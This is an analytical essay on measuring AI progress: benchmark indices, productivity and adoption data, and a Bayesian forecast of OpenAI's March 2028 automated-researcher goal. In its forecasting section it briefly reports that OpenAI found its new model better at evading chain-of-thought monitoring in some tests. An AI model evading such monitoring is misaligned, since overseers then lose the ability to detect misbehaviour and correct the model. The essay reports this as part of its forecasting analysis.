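New benchmarks are often too hard to distinguish between weaker models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the problems (3%). The benchmark leaves plenty of room to measure further progress, but two models that solve nothing could still differ greatly in ability.

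A benchmark measures progress best in the middle of its range, but scores there can rise steeply even if ability is growing at a constant pace. If most of the problems are about equally hard, a small improvement in ability is enough to solve many of them at once. A rise from 20% to 80% in a few months may therefore reflect the choice of problems as much as progress in AI. Results also depend on how much computing power is used. OpenAI ran thousands of agents for days on its Navier–Stokes proof, so the 3% result on the Erdős problems doesn't contradict the proofs of famous conjectures announced this autumn.

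### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

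For example, suppose model A took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while model C took only a hard one and scored 95%. They can still be compared through model B, which took both and scored 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and B is about 2.94 units above it, because ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) is about 2.94. B's 50% means the hard benchmark's difficulty equals B's capability. C is another 2.94 units higher, so it is about 5.9 above A.

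Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI scales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, while the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 and estimates growth of about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year.

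People can bet on the index. In a March 2026 copy of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, bettors gave a 62% chance to a score of 170 or more. The record was then 158.6, and growth of 14 points a year would bring it to about 170 by the end of December. Bettors therefore leaned slightly towards faster growth than that. If the final figure is close to Astra's 167, it will be mild evidence against a speed-up.

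### What an ECI score does not mean

Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% better than one that scores 130. Epoch AI could have given the same two models scores of 0 and 20. Only comparisons between differences make sense, such as that the record score rose twice as fast in one period as in another.

Usefulness may not grow in a straight line even when the index does. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, a rise of 14 points a year would correspond to a doubling about every 130 days.

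In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) concludes from problems like this that no existing measure can show whether AI is accelerating. To show that, a measure would need units that each represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. He is right about gradual curves, which can appear or disappear when the scale changes. But a sudden change of pace at a particular date should show up on any smooth scale, so the 2024 speed-up doesn't depend on Epoch AI's choice of units.

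The evidence for a speed-up depends on noisy data. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting speed-ups on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of cases where there was none. Even if it never missed a real one, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to about 40%. On the real data, the method estimated that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the factor of two they had set as the threshold. METR's chart supports this result by showing a similar change at about the same time, though both measures cover many of the same models.

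The index also compresses different skills into one number. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The index's benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and any leaked answers or faulty tasks in them affect the index. Researchers can check whether a conclusion still holds under a different index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, replaced the ECI with an index from Artificial Analysis and found that two of its main results kept the same direction.

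### From test scores to useful work

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

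METR's follow-up later that year found that the returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the tasks where it helped most. The first trial is weak evidence about today's tools, but it showed that developers can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up.

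MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and those steps may have become the bottleneck. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use.

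These results are strong evidence that AI lets people write more code, but much weaker evidence that users get more good software. They don't show that AI's abilities have stopped improving, because a better model would produce the same pattern if human review remained the slowest step.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested work that is harder to score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

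Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly. Still, the experiment directly tests the assumption in many timeline forecasts that AI able to run experiments will soon be able to do research. A benchmark of well-defined tasks would have counted the engineering as a success and not detected the failure in the research.

Progress in useful work can also take the form of lower cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra beat the previous one by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A customer could make three attempts for the old price of one, or use AI for jobs that were worth too little to automate at that price. A chart of scores alone would not show the drop in cost. The figures are OpenAI's own, so an independent test at a fixed budget would be better evidence.

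### Adoption and revenue

US firms are adopting AI fairly slowly. The share that use it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, the share would take almost five more years to reach half.

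AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

The two trends are compatible because the Census question counts a firm once, whether it has one chatbot subscription or runs thousands of agents. Most of the revenue growth probably comes from heavy users spending more. Revenue is better evidence of useful work than a test score, since customers can stop paying if the product doesn't help. But some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and others are still experimenting. The combined revenue of about $100 billion is small next to a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, so AI's effect on GDP is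 unsurprisingly hard to find.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the gap by distinguishing three stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. They argue that the last two can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and work around it. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. In medicine and other risky fields, such failures justify caution, which slows adoption further.

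Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institution to reorganise. A chatbot needs no new building or wiring on the user's side. The growth in revenue supports their argument, while the Census figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's better.

Wide adoption matters less for forecasts of AGI, because AI companies are the first to use their own systems. If AI can speed up AI research, only a few companies need to adopt it for that to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of a sudden economic boom, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon gain a particular ability. Their argument also implies that slow adoption is poor evidence of slow technical progress, since they expect adoption to be slow even if capability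 grows quickly.

### Arguments that carry little weight

A single impressive demonstration may be the best of many attempts. If a system succeeds 5% of the time and its maker tries 50 times, there is a 92% chance of at least one success. A system that succeeds half the time would almost certainly produce one too, so the demonstration favors the more reliable system by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A proof of a famous open problem is stronger evidence, because one correct proof is enough and nobody could have leaked the answer. It shows that AI can do such work, but not how often.

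Embarrassing errors are easy to find even when a system rarely fails. A system that fails once in 10,000 answers and gives a million answers a day will make 100 mistakes daily, and people will share the funniest. A failure rate on a fixed set of questions is far more useful, especially if someone also measured it for last year's model. It also matters which model made the mistake, since academic papers often test models well behind the best available.

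One disappointing release is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies choose when to release a model and what to call it. In Epoch AI's data, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then by 4.8 points in about two months. The first period alone could have suggested a stall and the second an explosion, but the average pace over the four months was close to 15 points a year.

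A release can also disappoint most users while extending what AI can do. thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. Earlier models already answer everyday questions about as well as possible, so people who ask only those see little improvement. A new model can also improve in some ways and get worse in others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made up answers much less often than its predecessor and did better office work overall, but presented that work less well.

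### What to look for by the end of 2027

A year of ECI results is enough to distinguish steady progress from faster or slower progress. Suppose steady progress would raise the record score by 14 points in 2027, faster progress by 22 and slower progress by 7, each with a standard deviation of 3 points to allow for measurement error and the timing of releases. A rise of 15 points would then be about 14 times as probable under steady progress as under faster progress, and 33 times as probable as under slower progress. Over two months, the expected gains would differ by only about a point, which is too little to measure.

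The table lists results that would favour each possibility. "Steady" means that progress continues at its recent pace, which is already fast by historical standards. The thresholds for the index, adoption and revenue come from extending recent growth, and the others are judgements. There are gaps between the thresholds because a result that falls in a gap favours neither side much. The rows about adoption and the economy are weaker tests of capability than the rows above them. In the last row, steady and slower progress would lead to the same result, so only a boom would be informative.

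| Observation | What it tests | Faster | Steady | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the ECI record during 2027 | Test scores | Over 20 points | 11–17 points | Under 8 points |
| FrontierMath Erdős, same problems and budget | Test scores | Over 75% | 15–60% | Under 10% |
| Repeat of the Kirgis experiment on at least 20 new unpublished papers | Useful work | Original authors accept most results | They accept some | They reject nearly all |
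| Increase in software releases due to AI | Useful work | Over 100%, with more downloads | 40–80% | Still about 30% |
| Share of US firms using AI, on the same Census question | Adoption | Over 38% | 27–33% | Under 25% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Useful work and adoption | Over $600 billion | $250–500 billion | Under $150 billion |
| Growth in US output per hour worked during 2027 | Economic effect | Over 4% | 1–3% | 1–3% |

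## One forecast assessed step by step: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike many forecasts, this one has a date, an earlier milestone that has come due, and published figures on the company's progress. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" in *Research acceleration*.

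OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the date since then, although it paused some of its work again in the autumn. On 18 November it released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a second progress report, also called *Research acceleration*. In the report, OpenAI added that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI", or recursive self-improvement. This limits OpenAI's stated aims but doesn't withdraw the target.

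### Step 1: Decide what would count

OpenAI has not precisely defined an automated AI researcher, and descriptions vary. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected systems that could do "more advanced AI research" than an intern, according to The Information. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported a plan for many AI agents working together, which Pachocki pictured as "a whole research lab in a data center". By September, OpenAI was describing a system that works under human supervision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, interpreted this as a system that sets its own research questions and needs less human input.

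A system slightly better than an intern could arrive within months, while a data centre that does the work of a whole laboratory could take years longer. A forecast needs one event, so suppose that by 31 March 2028 a single OpenAI system has to:

- take on 20 unanswered questions in AI research, each about a month's work (167 hours) for a skilled researcher;
- choose, run and write up the experiments itself, while people approve budgets and safety checks but don't correct the work;
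- produce at least 16 answers that outside researchers accept without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work.

A negative result counts if the work is sound. These criteria are stricter than OpenAI's wording, but two people who disagree about AI could both apply them.

OpenAI has not published a probability of meeting this target, and the target alone doesn't imply one. A company might set a target that it expects to hit nine times in ten, or one that it expects to miss more often than not because ambitious targets make people work harder.

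### Step 2: Choose a starting probability

One reference class is long-range technology forecasts, of which 37% passed Mullins's test. Another is dated promises by the leaders of AI companies. Todd found that what they promise in six months tends to take six to 18, so arriving on time is close to the best case. Nobody has a clean count for this class, so assume 15%. (From here on, every number that follows "assume" is the author's illustration, and readers can substitute their own.)

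The starting range is therefore 15% to 37%. Assume 25% as the central value, which is odds of 1 to 3.

Albright's 80% for forecasts about computing is left out, because the next step counts AI's steady improvement separately.

### Step 3: Read dates off the trend

The criteria require an 80% time horizon of 167 hours. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon on METR's tests was three hours, so it has to double 5.8 more times. The table uses METR's three doubling times and also shows the dates for a 50% horizon, which was at least 16 hours in April.

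| Pace | Doubling time | One month at 50% reliability | One month at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 196 days | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| Middle | 131 days | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| Fast | 89 days | February 2027 | September 2027 |

At 80% reliability, only the fast trend meets the target, though the middle one misses it by only about six weeks. If success on half of the projects were enough, all three trends would meet it. The same chart can therefore make the target look easy or like a close call, depending on how strictly the reader defines "automated researcher".

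Most technology forecasts don't have a measured trend that comes this close to the predicted date, so the trend is evidence in favour. If a trend this favourable would appear 60% of the time when the target will be met and 30% when it won't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The assumed ratio isn't higher because METR's tests are tidier than research.

### Step 4: Ask what could change the pace

OpenAI might slow down on purpose. Its staff check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Kahn reports that Pachocki wrote that this method is becoming less reliable and that he expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. The problem has probably got worse since then. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes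 OpenAI's finding that the new Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests.

But a pause doesn't always delay research much. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% during the following week, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. So restricting one model may barely slow research, although halting all training would slow it. The technologies in the old forecasts behind the base rate rarely faced deliberate pauses, so this risk needs a separate estimate, assumed here to be a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to make OpenAI miss the date.

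Progress could also slow without anyone choosing it. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It also expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

AI's help with research could instead speed progress up, as METR thinks it already has at Anthropic. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. If time horizons also grew 17% faster, the middle trend would reach one month at 80% reliability in January 2028 instead of May, before the March target.

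### Step 5: Discount for interest

OpenAI gains if people believe it is on schedule, so it would probably report strong progress whether or not it will meet the target. If we assume a 95% chance of such a report if the target will be met and an 80% chance if it won't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2.

The unflattering figures in OpenAI's reports deserve more weight than the phrase "strong progress", because the company had little to gain from publishing that its agents fail at most tasks in some kinds of work. Those figures are also the best evidence available for the next step.

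### Step 6: Add the direct evidence

OpenAI's earlier milestone was an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The company announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days.

The claim may well be true on that definition, because an intern can ask for help. But OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Reaching the milestone is therefore weak evidence that AI can complete a month's research alone. OpenAI also wrote the definition, made the measurements and graded the result.

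The November report has figures for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic formula can convert these success rates into a rough time horizon. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about 153 days. At that pace, agents would reach a month's work at 50% reliability in May 2029, and at 80% reliability later. If the October curve holds for much longer tasks, agents would now complete about one in 20 month-long projects without help.

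The estimate is rough because it rests on two groups of tasks at two dates, and the tasks changed over that period. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different work. Still, the tasks were real research tasks at the company that set the target, so they are more relevant than METR's tests.

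Success also varies with the kind of work. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete all three alone 7% of the time.

Agents are also weak at coming up with research ideas. Infobae reports that post-training and safety researchers credited people with every main idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers said the same about GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This is a small sign of progress on the part of research that agents do worst.

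Some other results are weaker evidence for this target than they sound. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Both results show that AI is very useful to researchers, but not that it can do research without them.

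Overall, the direct evidence counts slightly against the target. If OpenAI were going to meet it in 16 months, we might expect its agents to already complete more than a third of day-long tasks on their own. We assume a 50% chance of seeing figures this weak if OpenAI will meet the target and a 70% chance if it won't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7.

### Step 7: Combine the numbers

The starting odds of 1 to 3, multiplied by the three likelihood ratios, give

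1/3 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.56

Odds of 0.56 to 1 equal a probability of 36%. That figure assumes no deliberate slowdown, so multiplying it by the 80% chance of avoiding a long one gives about 29%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone. All the values are the author's illustrations, except the 37%.

| Assumption | Central value | Changed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
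| Starting probability | 25% | 15% or 37% | 18% or 40% |
| Likelihood ratio for the test trend | 2 | 1 or 4 | 18% or 42% |
| Likelihood ratio for OpenAI's statement | 1.2 | 1 or 1.5 | 25% or 33% |
| Likelihood ratio for the direct evidence | 0.7 | 0.4 or 1.2 | 19% or 39% |
| Chance of a long slowdown | 20% | 40% or 5% | 22% or 34% |

The test trend affects the result most, changing it by about 25 percentage points, followed by the starting probability. Someone who thinks METR's tests provide no evidence about research would use a ratio of 1 for the trend, while someone who thinks research will follow the same trend would use 4. OpenAI's statements about its own progress barely change the result. A reasonable estimate is about 29%, but it falls to 10% if the values used for the trend and the starting probability are both too high, and rises to 53% if both are too low.

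Changing the event being forecast affects the probability more than changing any of these numbers. If the question were only whether OpenAI will announce by the end of March 2028 that it has an automated AI researcher, we could assume a probability of 60%, because the company announced its intern on time and can again choose the definition. That is twice the central estimate, even though beliefs about AI are the same.

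### Comparing the result with other forecasts

In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar event a 30% chance for 2027 and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). A straight line between those figures gives about 38% by the end of March 2028, which is higher than 29% but well inside the range.

Clark's forecast is about a frontier model that can autonomously train its own successor. This is harder to meet than the criteria above because no person is involved, but easier because the successor could come from known methods. Clark argues that AI mostly advances when people scale a system up, see what breaks and fix it, which takes little original insight. He also describes an AI that "could plausibly" build its successor, so people could agree that a system had reached that point without anyone paying for the training run. These differences could easily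 account for nine points.

Clark's evidence fits his definition better than it fits the criteria above. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, AI systems train small models to do better on other tests. By April the best had scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts. Both tests give the AI a goal that someone else chose. Clark accepts that it isn't clear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. He put the probability for 2027 at only 30% because he thinks progress needs some creativity that AI hasn't yet clearly shown.

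Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If "expect" means 60%, the same 20% allowance for a slowdown reduces their forecast to 48%. That is higher than the estimate of 29%, even though their event is harder and has an earlier deadline, so definitions can't explain the gap. They give more weight to Anthropic's figures and to recent trends in AI's research judgement, while the 29% estimate relies more on how often OpenAI's agents succeed alone. More data from both companies could settle the disagreement.

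### Acting on the range

Whether 29% is high enough to act on depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Acting makes sense if the probability is above

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act in time)

Suppose a regulator would waste $5 million if it trained inspectors for automated research that didn't arrive, and would face $95 million in damage if the research arrived and nobody could inspect it. Training inspectors is then worthwhile if the probability of arrival is above 5%. The whole range of estimates, from 10% to 53%, is above that threshold, so the regulator should start training inspectors and doesn't need to settle which estimate is right.

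A university considering closing its doctoral programme in AI has the opposite problem. If closing it needlessly would be nine times as harmful as keeping it open too long, the threshold for closing it is 90%. That is far above the top of the range, so the programme should stay open. The same forecast can therefore justify different decisions by the regulator and the university.

The forecast is least helpful when the threshold for a decision falls inside the forecast's range. For example, a doctoral student might plan to switch to a topic that is harder to automate if the chance were above 40%. The central estimate is below that threshold, so she would stay, but several reasonable changes to the assumptions would raise it enough for her to switch. If waiting a few months would do little harm, she should wait and decide in advance what evidence to look for.

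OpenAI's success rates offer a good test. If agents keep improving at their recent pace, by May 2027 they should complete about half of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. To meet the strict criteria by March 2028, they would need to be improving much faster, and the May figure should be nearer 75%. If a result near 75% is three times as likely when the target will be met as when it won't, seeing one would raise her estimate from 29% to 55%, and she should then switch.
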